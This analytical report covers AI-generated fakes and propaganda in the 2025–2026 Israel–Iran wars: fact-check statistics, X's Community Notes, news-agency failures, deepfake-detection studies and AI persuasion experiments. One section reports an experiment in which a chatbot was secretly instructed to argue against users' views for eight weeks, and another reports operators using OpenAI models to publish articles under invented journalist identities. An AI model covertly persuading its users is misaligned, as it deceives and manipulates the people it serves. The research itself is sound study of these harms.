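- It did not cover recycled or video-game footage. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, reposted a clip from the game War Thunder as real combat and deleted it after a Community Note, according to TechBriefly's *BBC Verify* (2026).
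- It threatened only people who wanted X's money. A government that posts propaganda loses nothing when X stops paying it.
- It relied on volunteers in the hours when they were busiest. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that a company can move its own staff to a crisis, but X's test for whether a note is helpful stays the same.

Enforcement looked weak in the first weeks. Nikita Bier, who had announced the rule, asked one paying subscriber to label an AI video of the Burj Khalifa on fire. The user ignored him, and the post passed two million views. Joe Bodnar of ISD said his feeds were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. He pointed to a clip of an Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike on Israel that had more views than Bier's announcement and came from an account eligible for payment. X did not answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had stopped paying.

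The rule may still have done some good. Bodnar was describing what he saw and had no count from before 3 March to compare it with. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, called the rule a "great complement" to Community Notes. X closed its revenue-sharing programme in September without publishing figures that would show whether the rule had helped.

Iranian officials and media outlets under state control held more than two dozen premium accounts on X, according to a Tech Transparency Project report cited by AFP. X therefore seemed to be earning money from them, possibly in breach of US sanctions.

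### Propaganda that does not pretend

Iran's Lego-style videos run for several minutes and tell a story. Emerson Brooking of DFRLab told the Reuters Institute that they were the real innovation of the war, because their novelty kept people watching. These and similar clips present Trump as Netanyahu's puppet and taunt him about the Epstein files. Iranian embassies also posted jokes, including old funny clips unrelated to the war.

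The White House's edited strike clips also referred to games such as Wii Sports. Brooking said they used AI only periodically. He saw no story in them, just a series of explosions and an implied threat of more. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the White House stopped posting the clips after critics accused it of turning war into a game, but the newspaper is a weak source to rely on alone for this claim.

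It is clear who published the White House videos, but the Lego-style videos are harder to place because the Reuters Institute attributes them to "the Iranian camp", which could mean the government or its supporters. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch fears that both sides' videos make war seem unreal by presenting it as entertainment, and that this could lead to more harm to civilians.

An account that is open about some of its AI use can still deceive people. In 2025 the X account @TelAviv_Tehran, which promoted friendship between Israelis and Iranians, acknowledged that its reporter "Sarina" was AI-generated. Four minutes after PRISONBREAK's Evin video appeared, the account posted an AI video that supposedly showed the prison burning. Citizen Lab concluded with medium confidence that the account was coordinating with PRISONBREAK.

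### How fakes got into the news

In 2026 fake pictures reached European newsrooms through the photo agencies they pay for reliable images. ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran from its database in early March because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. The Dutch broadcaster RTL found that it had used three fakes, and Der Spiegel and DW also found fakes in their own coverage. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* also names the newspapers Die Zeit and Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcasters WDR and Deutschlandfunk as affected.

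The Iranian agency SalamPix supplied the pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to the larger agencies. Each buyer trusted its supplier. German law generally allows the media to rely on material from news agencies, and DW alone receives about 140,000 agency images a day, far too many to examine closely. One picture of a supposed missile strike in Tehran had meaningless marks in place of Persian writing on a wall and a car.

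The Decoder's headline calls these images Iranian propaganda, which may be premature. One was captioned as showing security forces opening fire on protesters in January 2026, and another supposedly showed an anti-government protest in 2022. Iranian officials had little reason to distribute either, but a business that sells dramatic photographs had a reason to make both. The 2022 picture also suggests that the agencies had been passing on AI images for more than three years before anyone noticed.

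AI can also alter pictures of real events. The Express Tribune's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026), another AFP report, describes a sharp image of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The encounter was real, but someone had used AI to "enhance" the picture, which several media outlets published. Experts told AFP that such changes can subtly distort what people think happened.

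### Who was responsible

It is often easy to establish who published a fake and hard to establish who made it.

| Material | Who published it | Evidence of a government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Ruins of Tel Aviv and downed F-35s, 2025 | Iranian state television and other Iranian outlets | Clear for publication; the makers are mostly unknown |
| Texts telling Israelis to avoid shelters, 2025 | Unknown sender | Israeli officials suspected Iran or its supporters |
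| Evin Prison video, 2025 | PRISONBREAK, then Israel's foreign minister | Clear for the minister's post; Israel is the most likely operator of the network |
| Captured US soldiers, 2026 | X accounts, many of them paying subscribers | None |
| Satellite picture of a radar, 2026 | Tehran Times | Clear for publication by a state-linked newspaper; the maker is unknown |
| Netanyahu speaking Farsi, 2026 | His official account | Certain |
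| SalamPix photographs, 2026 | An Iranian photo agency | None |

Tuquero (2026), reporting for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Iran released AI imagery through state-affiliated channels during the war and used false social media accounts to spread its message. In June 2026 Israel's Diaspora Ministry described dozens of Iranian accounts that posed as Israelis and exaggerated the damage in Israel, according to Israel National News' *Iranian online accounts exposed for impersonating Israelis* (2026). The ministry belongs to a government at war with Iran, so its report needs independent confirmation.

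Recycled footage continued to circulate. On 5 October, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old footage* (2026) found that one video combined clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fake content.

Later that week OpenAI reported that people working from Iran had used its models and the identities of invented journalists to get articles published abroad. The articles criticised the American war, and the targets included US media, according to Panousis (2026), writing for the Greek news site iefimerida. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reports that AI gave such operators greater scale, more fluent language and better editing. Publishing through real outlets also gave them an existing readership, which the Israeli firm STOIC had lacked in 2024, when its fake accounts interacted almost entirely with one another.

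## How much wartime falsehood is made with AI, and how many people see it?

About one in five of the false claims that fact-checkers examined during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran involved AI. Yasur, Ram and Ring (2025) produced this figure for the Israel Internet Association, a non-profit, in a study published in English as *Ballistic Fakes*. Their count is the most detailed available for a single war, but it covers only the claims that fact-checkers chose to examine. AI's share of all wartime falsehoods could be higher or lower, as could its share of the falsehoods that people see. Researchers try to estimate both shares from fact-checks, volunteers' corrections and view counts, each of which has its own bias.

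### The war of June 2025

Yasur and colleagues searched Google's Fact Check Explorer, a database of fact-checks from around the world, for the words "Israel" and "Iran" in 17 languages. They removed results unrelated to the war and split those that covered several fakes, which left 534 fact-checks from 13 to 24 June. The database contained none by Israeli organisations, so they added 58 that two Israeli groups, FakeReporter and Bodkim, had posted on X. An outside coder recorded what kind of deception each fact-check described and which side it would benefit.

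The study covers 592 fact-checks, of which 111 (19%) concerned AI material. Its headline figure of 20% refers only to the 534 fact-checks in Google's database, of which 105 concerned AI material. The other six AI cases came from the Israeli groups.

| Type of deception | Share of the 534 fact-checks |
|---|---|
| Wrong time | 76% |
| Misleading framing | 71% |
| Wrong place | 63% |
| AI-made | 20% |
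| Entirely invented claim | 15% |
| Edited without AI | 5% |
| Impersonation of an official source | 2% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because one item can deceive in several ways. For example, a video of an old explosion in China captioned as Haifa is presented with the wrong time and place. Yasur and colleagues found at least one of the first three faults in 470 fact-checks, or 88%, and concluded that most of the false material was real footage out of context.

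That conclusion is right, but 88% is too high because it includes some AI items. The 470 out-of-context items and the 105 AI items add up to 575, 41 more than the number of fact-checks, so at least 41 AI items must also have counted as out of context. AI clips get recycled too, and some 27% of the AI items had circulated before the war, mostly in the preceding weeks or months. Out-of-context material made without AI therefore accounted for 365 to 429 of the fact-checks, or 68% to 80%. That count still includes 14 clips from video games.

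In an email announcing the study, Ring called AI the leading tool for producing and manipulating false content. AI did appear four times as often as ordinary editing, but most people who spread falsehoods about the war reposted existing videos with new captions.

AI featured in 41% of the still images and 17% of the videos. AI items showed damage to buildings or infrastructure more often than out-of-context items did (56% against 49%), but showed explosions less often (27% against 43%). This is probably because old footage of explosions is plentiful and looks much alike, whereas no old footage exists of Ben Gurion Airport in ruins. If so, AI is most useful when a propagandist needs a picture of a particular place.

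### Which side the fakes favoured

In 72% of the 534 fact-checks the falsehood could have served Iran, and in 24% it could have served Israel. Among the AI items the split was 90% to 10%. The Jerusalem Post called the second set of figures "even starker", which might suggest that AI was responsible for the imbalance. Some arithmetic shows that it was not:

- 72% of 534 is about 384 falsehoods that favoured Iran.
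- 90% of 105 is about 94 AI-made falsehoods that favoured Iran.
- This leaves about 290 that favoured Iran among the 429 items made without AI, or 68%.

Two-thirds of the falsehoods made without AI also favoured Iran. About a quarter of the falsehoods that favoured Iran were made with AI, compared with about 8% of those that favoured Israel.

The coder judged who might benefit from each fake, which doesn't show who made it. Israel's air superiority may explain much of the pattern, since Iran's supporters had more reason to invent successes. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) suggests another cause. Israel had asked people not to share pictures of the places missiles hit, so real images were scarce and fake ones had less competition.

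The Israeli fact-checkers' results were almost the reverse. Of the 58 falsehoods they examined, 57% could have served Israel and 34% Iran. Yasur and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups act as critical watchdogs at home. Both sets of fact-checks cover the same twelve days, so the difference also shows how much these percentages depend on who does the checking. The AI share also varied between the Israeli groups. Six of FakeReporter's 38 fact-checks concerned AI, but none of Bodkim's 20 did, because Bodkim concentrated on claims by politicians and the news media.

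### Why fact-checks are a distorted sample

Fact-checkers usually pick claims that are spreading widely and that they can disprove. This selection raises the share of AI-made falsehoods among the claims they check in some ways and lowers it in others.

Some factors push the share up. Dozens of organisations may examine the same viral fake, and each of their articles counts separately. Yasur and colleagues acknowledge that AI pictures of downed Israeli jets, which many organisations debunked, may have raised the total. Other factors push the share down. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, can expose an old video in minutes. A good AI fake has no earlier copy to find, and the best ones may never enter the sample because nobody recognises them.

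Only 3% of the international fact-checks concerned text, compared with 31% of the Israeli ones, so the study provides almost no evidence about text from language models. Yasur and colleagues also found no fact-checks of claims made in live video streams, which are difficult to monitor or check afterwards.

A few organisations published many of the 534 fact-checks. Misbar, which Yasur and colleagues list under Jordan, published 134, and the news agency AFP published 64. A change in either one's priorities could move the AI share by several percentage points.

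For these reasons, a small difference between two wars means little. In May 2025, AI featured in at most 19% of the fact-checks that the Indian site BOOM published about the fighting between India and Pakistan. The figure for Iran and Israel a month later was 20%. The two shares do not show a jump, although observers described a sudden flood of AI fakes in June.

There may still have been a flood of AI fakes, because a minority of fakes can attract most of the attention. The Israeli study gives each fact-check equal weight, regardless of how many views its subject had. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that includes fact-checking organisations, found that AI videos of the war were the most widely circulated false story in the EU that June.

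### The European series

EDMO also provides the longest regular series on AI's share of falsehoods. In a monthly questionnaire, it asks its member organisations how many fact-checks they published and how many of those concerned AI-made or AI-altered material. It has 55 member organisations, according to an interview its coordinator gave to the EESC, an EU advisory body. Usually a little over thirty reply.

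The June 2025 figures come from EDMO's brief on the Israel–Iran war, and the October figures come from NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025). The later figures come from EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) and *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). The last column shows the number of AI fact-checks divided by the number of organisations that replied.

| Month | Organisations | All fact-checks | On AI material | AI share | AI fact-checks per organisation |
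|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 31 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% | 4.7 |
| October 2025 | 32 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | 6.6 |
| December 2025 | 38 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | 6.6 |
| June 2026 | 32 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | 6.6 |

EDMO described the figures for June and October 2025 as records. The share fell in April and May 2026 and rose again in June and July, according to *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026), a report by the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP. EDMO puts the increase from May to June at four percentage points, so the share in May was about 11%.

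The last column shows that the average organisation went from fewer than five AI fact-checks a month in June 2025 to between six and seven in October. It was at the same level in December and the following June. The AI share still grew from 12% to 15% between October 2025 and June 2026, because the organisations published fewer fact-checks about everything else. Total output was lower still in February 2026, when EDMO's *Rapport mensuel n° 57* (2026) counted 1,253 fact-checks from 32 organisations. The calculation is rough because different organisations reply each month and some are much larger than others. A rising share does not necessarily mean more AI fakes, and a flat number of fact-checks might only mean that fact-checkers have no time for more.

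The series also covers every subject, so it is a poor guide to wartime falsehood. EDMO attributed the June 2025 record mainly to the fighting between Israel and Iran, which accounted for 212 fact-checks. A year later it attributed the rise to the football World Cup, which prompted AI videos of invented female fans, often sexualised. Only 18 of the 1,361 fact-checks that month were about the war between Iran, Israel and the United States.

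That war had produced far more in the spring. According to EDMO's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 58 is out*, false claims about it quickly became one of the largest waves of disinformation ever detected in the EU. Wartime falsehood seems to arrive in bursts of a few weeks, which a monthly average over all subjects partly hides. The war in Ukraine is the exception, accounting for about a tenth of European fact-checks in both June 2025 and June 2026. In September 2026, EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* still listed misleading or AI-made scenes of Ukrainians being taken to the front by force among the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe.

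### What volunteers flag on X

Community Notes provides a different kind of sample, because X's users choose which posts to correct and X publishes the data. A note becomes public only if raters with differing views find it helpful.

X's algorithm does not ask volunteers about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from how they have rated earlier notes. The core of the published version is a model that predicts the rating *r* that user *u* will give note *n*:

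*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the user is. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm learns from the ratings. If a note appeals to one camp and annoys the other, the product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ explains its ratings. If both camps like it, the product cannot explain the ratings, so the model gives the note a high *i*ₙ. The note appears publicly when *i*ₙ passes a fixed threshold.

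This design makes it hard for one side to use notes against the other, but it is slow and leaves most notes hidden. War is especially difficult because supporters of Iran and supporters of Israel may disagree about a video even when the evidence is clear, which keeps the note hidden. According to Brookings, the share of notes that volunteers rated helpful has declined over time.

Brookings searched all the notes, including the hidden ones, for words related to AI. Such words appeared in 1.5% of notes around the 2024 US election and in 7% to 8% in early 2026. In the first weeks of the 2026 Iran war, more than 5,000 notes contained them, the highest level since generative AI tools became widely available. If the 7% to 8% share held during those weeks, volunteers wrote roughly 60,000 to 70,000 notes, more than nine in ten of which did not mention AI.

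The figure of 5,000 is often likely to be read as a count of AI fakes about Iran, but it could be wrong in either direction:

- Brookings describes no filter for the subject of the post, so the total probably includes notes about celebrities, American politics and anything else people discussed in those weeks.
- The search terms include "bot" and "bots", which people also use for automated accounts, and "palm", the name of an old Google model. Palm Jumeirah is an artificial island in Dubai, a city that Iran was attacking.
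- The terms are in English, so the search would miss many notes in Persian, Arabic or Hebrew.
- Several volunteers can write notes on the same post.
- A volunteer can be wrong. Brookings stresses that a mention of AI does not prove that anyone used it, and thinks it likely that some notes dismissed genuine material.

The last problem makes the trend hard to interpret, because if people have become quicker to suspect AI, the share of notes that mention it would rise even if the number of fakes stayed the same. The fivefold increase is reasonable evidence that AI became a much larger part of arguments on X about what is real, but weaker evidence of how much of the material on X was AI-made.

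Brookings also found that the share had been at 7% to 8% for about two months, including the weeks before the war. A terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney and violence involving US immigration officers in Minnesota had already brought surges of AI material. The war increased the number of notes about AI, but it seems to have increased other notes at a similar rate.

### Views and people

View counts come closer to measuring reach than counts of items in fact-checks and notes do. Yasur and colleagues cite a BBC report that AI videos of the June 2025 Iran war had more than 100 million views. Early in the 2026 Iran war, BBC Verify reported that the fakes it had examined had hundreds of millions of views.

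These totals include repeat views and views by automated accounts. Adding up the views of many copies compounds the problem, because people who follow news of a war are likely to see several of them. If *V* is the total number of views, *b* the share that comes from automated accounts and *k* the average number of views per person, the number of people reached is:

people = *V* × (1 − *b*) ÷ *k*

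Suppose that a set of fakes has 145 million views and that a tenth of those views are automated. If each person accounted for five views, the fakes reached about 26 million people, but if each accounted for twenty, they reached about 6.5 million. Outsiders usually know the total number of views but not the automated share or the number of views per person, so the same total could mean very different audience sizes. The viewers may also live anywhere, so a fake about Tel Aviv with ten million views could have had almost no viewers in Israel or Iran.

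The 145 million views in this example come from a real estimate by Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting disinformation. According to J-Wire's *Iran War and AI fuel fake images* (2026), Cyabra reported that tens of thousands of mostly pro-Iranian TikTok accounts shared content that got that many views in the first two weeks of the 2026 war. Cyabra has a commercial interest in large numbers, and J-Wire does not explain how the company identified the accounts or whether all of the content was AI-made.

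Even if the figure is accurate, it is modest for a platform of TikTok's size. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 accounts, so each averaged at most about 7,000 views over two weeks. TikTok has more than a billion users, so the total is about one view for every seven users. A few videos probably had millions of views and most had very few, as is usual on social media.

View counts can also understate the audience. WhatsApp and private Telegram groups show no public totals, and views of screenshots and downloaded copies are not added to the original post's count. Online counts miss television viewers too. According to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, major Israeli broadcasters aired old videos and AI-generated material from social media during both Iran wars, and in one case showed flight simulator footage as real bombing.

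These errors do not cancel out in any predictable way. A clip that stays on X probably reached fewer people than its view count, but one that a national broadcaster picks up may have reached many more. View counts are most useful for comparing posts on the same platform in the same week, because the distortions are similar. To work out what share of people's information about a war was fake, a researcher would also need the views of genuine footage and ordinary news reports, and only the platforms have the full records.

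### Grading covert operations

Because raw totals are unreliable, investigators of covert propaganda often measure how far a message spread beyond the accounts that planted it. They usually use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an influence operations researcher who later joined OpenAI, published through Brookings in 2020.

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stayed on one platform, within the community where it began |
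| 2 | It spread to other communities on one platform, or appeared on several platforms without spreading on any |
| 3 | It spread to new communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media repeated it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people amplified it |
| 6 | It led to a policy response, violence or another concrete action, or carried a call for violence |

The scale has an advantage over view counts because a network of fake accounts cannot raise its grade by commenting on its own posts. This is why OpenAI gave the Israeli firm STOIC only a 2 in 2024. None of the five covert operations graded in the same report scored higher than 2.

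Those grades are good evidence that AI-written text did not attract an audience by itself in 2024. They are weaker evidence about the wars of 2025 and 2026, when operators could generate realistic video. The PRISONBREAK network's fake video of the strike on Evin Prison would rank higher by Nimmo's definitions. The New York Times and the BBC used it, which meets the test for category 4, and Israel's foreign minister shared it, which arguably meets the test for category 5.

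The Evin case also shows a weakness in the scale. Its categories depend on the most prominent person or outlet to repeat a message, not on how many people then saw it. One careless post by a minister can move an obscure operation up several categories, while a clip that millions of people watch on a single platform may never get past category 2.

OpenAI can only grade the operations it catches, so it misses any that hide their use of AI well enough. Much of the AI material in the Iran wars came from unconnected people who wanted views. The Breakout Scale was designed for campaigns, so it has no grade for thousands of such people separately posting AI-made scenes of, for example, a burning skyscraper.

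## Do people believe AI fakes and AI propaganda, and do they change their minds?

In a 2026 test, volunteers recognised 53% of fully AI-generated clips of someone speaking as fake, but also called 24% of the genuine clips fake (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026, *DF26*). The generated clips came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, each judged 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake. Some of the fakes came from two older collections of face swaps and animated faces, and the volunteers recognised 75% of the fakes from one and 70% from the other. The same people judged all three sets and did about equally well on the genuine clips in each, so this is good evidence that fully generated video is harder to spot than the deepfakes of a few years ago.

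### Better than guessing, but not by much

Shykula and colleagues describe 53% as barely above chance, but that is too pessimistic. Someone who guesses blindly and calls 24% of all clips fake will catch 24% of the fakes, not half of them. The usual measure of how well people tell two things apart takes this into account:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of fakes that people recognise, and *F* is the share of genuine clips they wrongly call fake. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, which is 0 for 50% and about −0.7 for 24%. A *d*′ of zero means people cannot tell fakes from genuine clips. The values below are rough because they come from group averages.

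| Test | Fakes recognised | Genuine clips called fake | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula: face swaps and talking faces (Celeb-DF++) | 75% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Shykula: altered and animated speakers (DeepSpeak v2) | 70% | 27% | 1.1 |
| Shykula: seven generators of 2025–26 | 53% | 24% | 0.8 |
| Sarfraz: clips animated from a still image | 79% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Sarfraz: clips made from a written description | 43% | 36% | 0.2 |

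The last two rows come from Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, who asked 87 people to judge historical scenes, film material and natural landscapes. Participants could barely distinguish real footage from clips generated from a written description, which is how most invented battle scenes are made.

The two studies got different results for clips generated from a still image, a technique Hany Farid suspected in the Evin Prison video. These were the easiest fakes for Sarfraz's participants to spot, but Shykula's volunteers caught only 25% of those made with LTX 2.3, a generator that anyone can download. They called genuine clips fake at almost exactly the same rate. The subjects and the software differed between the studies, so neither shows how convincing a typical animated photograph is.

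Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, with fakes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with an average *d*′ of 0.66. *Synthetic Realities* found 60% accuracy. Accuracy was slightly lower for older fakes. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average of 55.5%, or 57% for video alone. The newer tests used different clips and people, so the comparison does not show that viewers have improved. *DF26* found that newer video was harder to judge within a single study.

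How well people spot fake still images depends heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, people got only 54% right, but the test used deliberately difficult cases. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, measured 85% accuracy among 1,664 people judging portraits from two leading systems of mid-2025. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found that people spotted GPT-5's faces more easily than those of StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. They attribute this to the newer system's overly polished look. Pictures of war are often dark, shaky and compressed, which may hide that kind of polish.

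Kim and Kim found that, among people using phones, accuracy also fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points per year, or about 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Shykula's student volunteers were therefore probably better at the task than most people who watch a war on their phones.

Voices are also hard to judge. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time, and identified a voice as AI-made only about 60% of the time. This helps explain why editors accepted the cloned voice of Pakistan's military spokesman. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that cloned voices did not seem more human than real ones, although some AI faces do seem more human than real faces.

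Training helps people tell AI images from real ones. After a short video and practice questions about GPT-5's typical flaws, Guo's participants improved from 82% to 94% on single images, and their performance had not declined significantly five months later. General training, which covered several generators, did not significantly improve their results on GPT-5. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found gains among professionals as well. The more effective, generator-specific training is harder to use, because someone looking at a supposed missile strike does not know which generator, if any, made the image.

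These tests also overstate how well people spot fakes, because participants know that some clips are fake and look for signs, while a person scrolling through a feed may never ask whether a clip is real. The tests are also misleading because half their clips are fake, a far larger share than in most news. If one clip in ten were fake and a suspicious viewer performed as Shykula's volunteers did, then out of 1,000 clips the viewer would correctly reject 53 fakes and wrongly reject 216 genuine ones, or about four genuine clips for every fake caught.

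### How far people trust their own eyes

Most Americans doubt that they can tell well whether people or AI made pictures, videos and text. According to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*, 76% of about 5,000 adults in a Pew Research Center survey thought it extremely or very important to be able to do so, but only 12% felt confident that they could. The survey predates the Iran war. Pew published it in September 2025 and cited it again six months later in *AI images blur reality of Iran war* (2026).

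Two months after Pew's poll, Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* reported that 71% of 1,000 adults had at least some confidence, which seems to contradict Pew's result. Much of the gap comes from which answers each pollster counted as confident. Verasight's 71% includes the 26% who were only "somewhat" confident, and 11% were completely confident, close to Pew's figure for those who felt sure of themselves. Verasight also asked only about video. Neither poll shows whether respondents' confidence was justified.

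Xue and colleagues found that participants on average predicted their own scores almost perfectly, but ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high compared with other people. Those who were overconfident about individual clips were also more willing to share clips with family or friends. This is a correlation, and the clips showed things like people cooking, so it may not apply to war footage. In another experiment, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people recognised 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes but felt equally confident about both, so confidence is a poor guide to which videos need checking.

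### Does video deceive more than words?

Spotting a fake is different from disbelieving its message. Someone might guess that the clip of the burning Burj Khalifa was AI-made and still believe, correctly, that Iran had attacked Dubai. Someone else might think a clip is real footage but reject its caption. The marginal effect of AI depends on how persuasive a fake video is compared with the same falsehood told another way.

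The best-known test of this used older technology. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger first circulated *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* in 2021. In a simulated news feed, they showed some of their 5,750 American participants deepfake videos of Senator Elizabeth Warren in invented scandals. Others got the same scandals as audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the videos believed them, but the audio and text versions deceived people about as often. This supports Hwang's view that propagandists do not need realism.

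The result may not hold for the video of 2026. Written lies were as convincing in 2020 as they are now, but fake video has improved greatly, so any advantage it has over text should have grown. The experiment also used a scandal about a senator, which a sentence can convey in full, whereas a claim that a particular radar station was destroyed is easier to doubt without a picture. Repeating the experiment with current generators and scenes of war would test whether the result still holds.

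Deepfakes may also affect people in ways that questions about belief don't measure. *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. Their effects on credibility and willingness to share depended on how media-literate the viewers were. These results are compatible with Alexios Mantzarlis's idea that an AI image lingers in the mind whether or not it looks real, though the analysis did not test it.

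### Propaganda that people read, and chatbots that argue

Experiments on AI-written propaganda measure belief change more directly. The most relevant older study is *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), by Josh Goldstein (lead author of the 2023 report on influence operations) and colleagues. They took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns, several of them about Syria, and had GPT-3, a 2020 model, write new articles making the same points. They then surveyed 8,221 American adults.

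Among participants who had read no article on the subject, 24% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the prompt or discarded the weaker drafts, the AI text was at least as persuasive as the original. This matches the result of the DC Weekly experiment by Wack and colleagues, and both experiments tested models that are now far out of date.

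Since 2025 the research has moved towards chatbots that argue with people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 responses, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These percentages are increases in the size of the effect, not in the share of people who changed their minds. Personalised arguments and model size mattered less. The most persuasive methods filled conversations with factual claims but also made those claims less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 claims. This matters for wartime propaganda because few readers can check a claim about losses at the front during a conversation.

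Later research measured what people did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted with AI about something neutral. Conversations took about seven minutes, and signatures counted only if people completed them with a name and email address. People urged to sign were more likely to do so than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

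Across the 15 conditions of the first study, how much the chatbot changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it gained (the correlation was 0.05). Filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16 points. Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

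That finding complicates the idea that a fake must change beliefs before it can change behaviour. A message may achieve more by prompting sympathisers to act. The PRISONBREAK network's appeals to free the prisoners at Evin were of this kind, since they addressed Iranians who already hated the prison. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they tested only actions that demand little, such as signing a petition, which takes a minute and carries no danger. Walking towards a prison under bombardment, or leaving a trench, is far more dangerous.

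### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Nearly all of these studies paid people to pay attention. The largest test of what happens when people use AI for their own purposes is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

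For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
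|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so it allows comparisons between questions with different scales. The hidden campaign had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, and its one-point change in support was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

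Part of the problem was that many people never encountered the subject. After five weeks only a third of the group had, so Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden argument was also weaker because it was a passing remark rather than a sustained case, with a median of 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open conversation.

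The hidden campaign also made people slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and it made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The experiment ended on 1 October 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran. Queries about that war made up only 0.7% of conversations, which suggests that even a hostile chatbot owner would rarely get a natural chance to discuss it. The study is less informative about the fakes described in earlier sections, most of which reached people through feeds, news sites and television without anyone having to ask.

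### From the laboratory to a war

Very few experiments have studied people living through a war. No published study appears to have shown AI fakes of the fighting to a random sample of Ukrainians, Israelis or Iranians during their wars and compared their beliefs with those of people who had not seen the fakes. The readers in both propaganda experiments were Americans, for whom Syria and Ukraine were distant wars. Estimates for people living through a war are therefore extrapolations, and wartime conditions could make the effect larger or smaller.

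The clearest difference between an experiment and a social media feed is attention, since only the experiment makes people read an article to the end. But people pay unusually close attention to war news in the first days of fighting, so experiments may exaggerate an article's effect less then than they do for a topic like basic income at an ordinary time.

Experiments also usually present one side of an argument with no reply. The fake surrender video in Ukraine, however, was met with both a warning and a denial. Iranians were closer to the experimental conditions during the internet blackout of June 2025, and Indian viewers were in between because they could see only some of the Pakistani denials.

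Most experiments measure opinions minutes after the message. Velez and colleagues have some evidence of how quickly such effects fade. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. Attitudes toward social media improved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This fading matters a lot to a propagandist who wants the public to give up over months, but hardly at all to one who wants soldiers to flee tonight.

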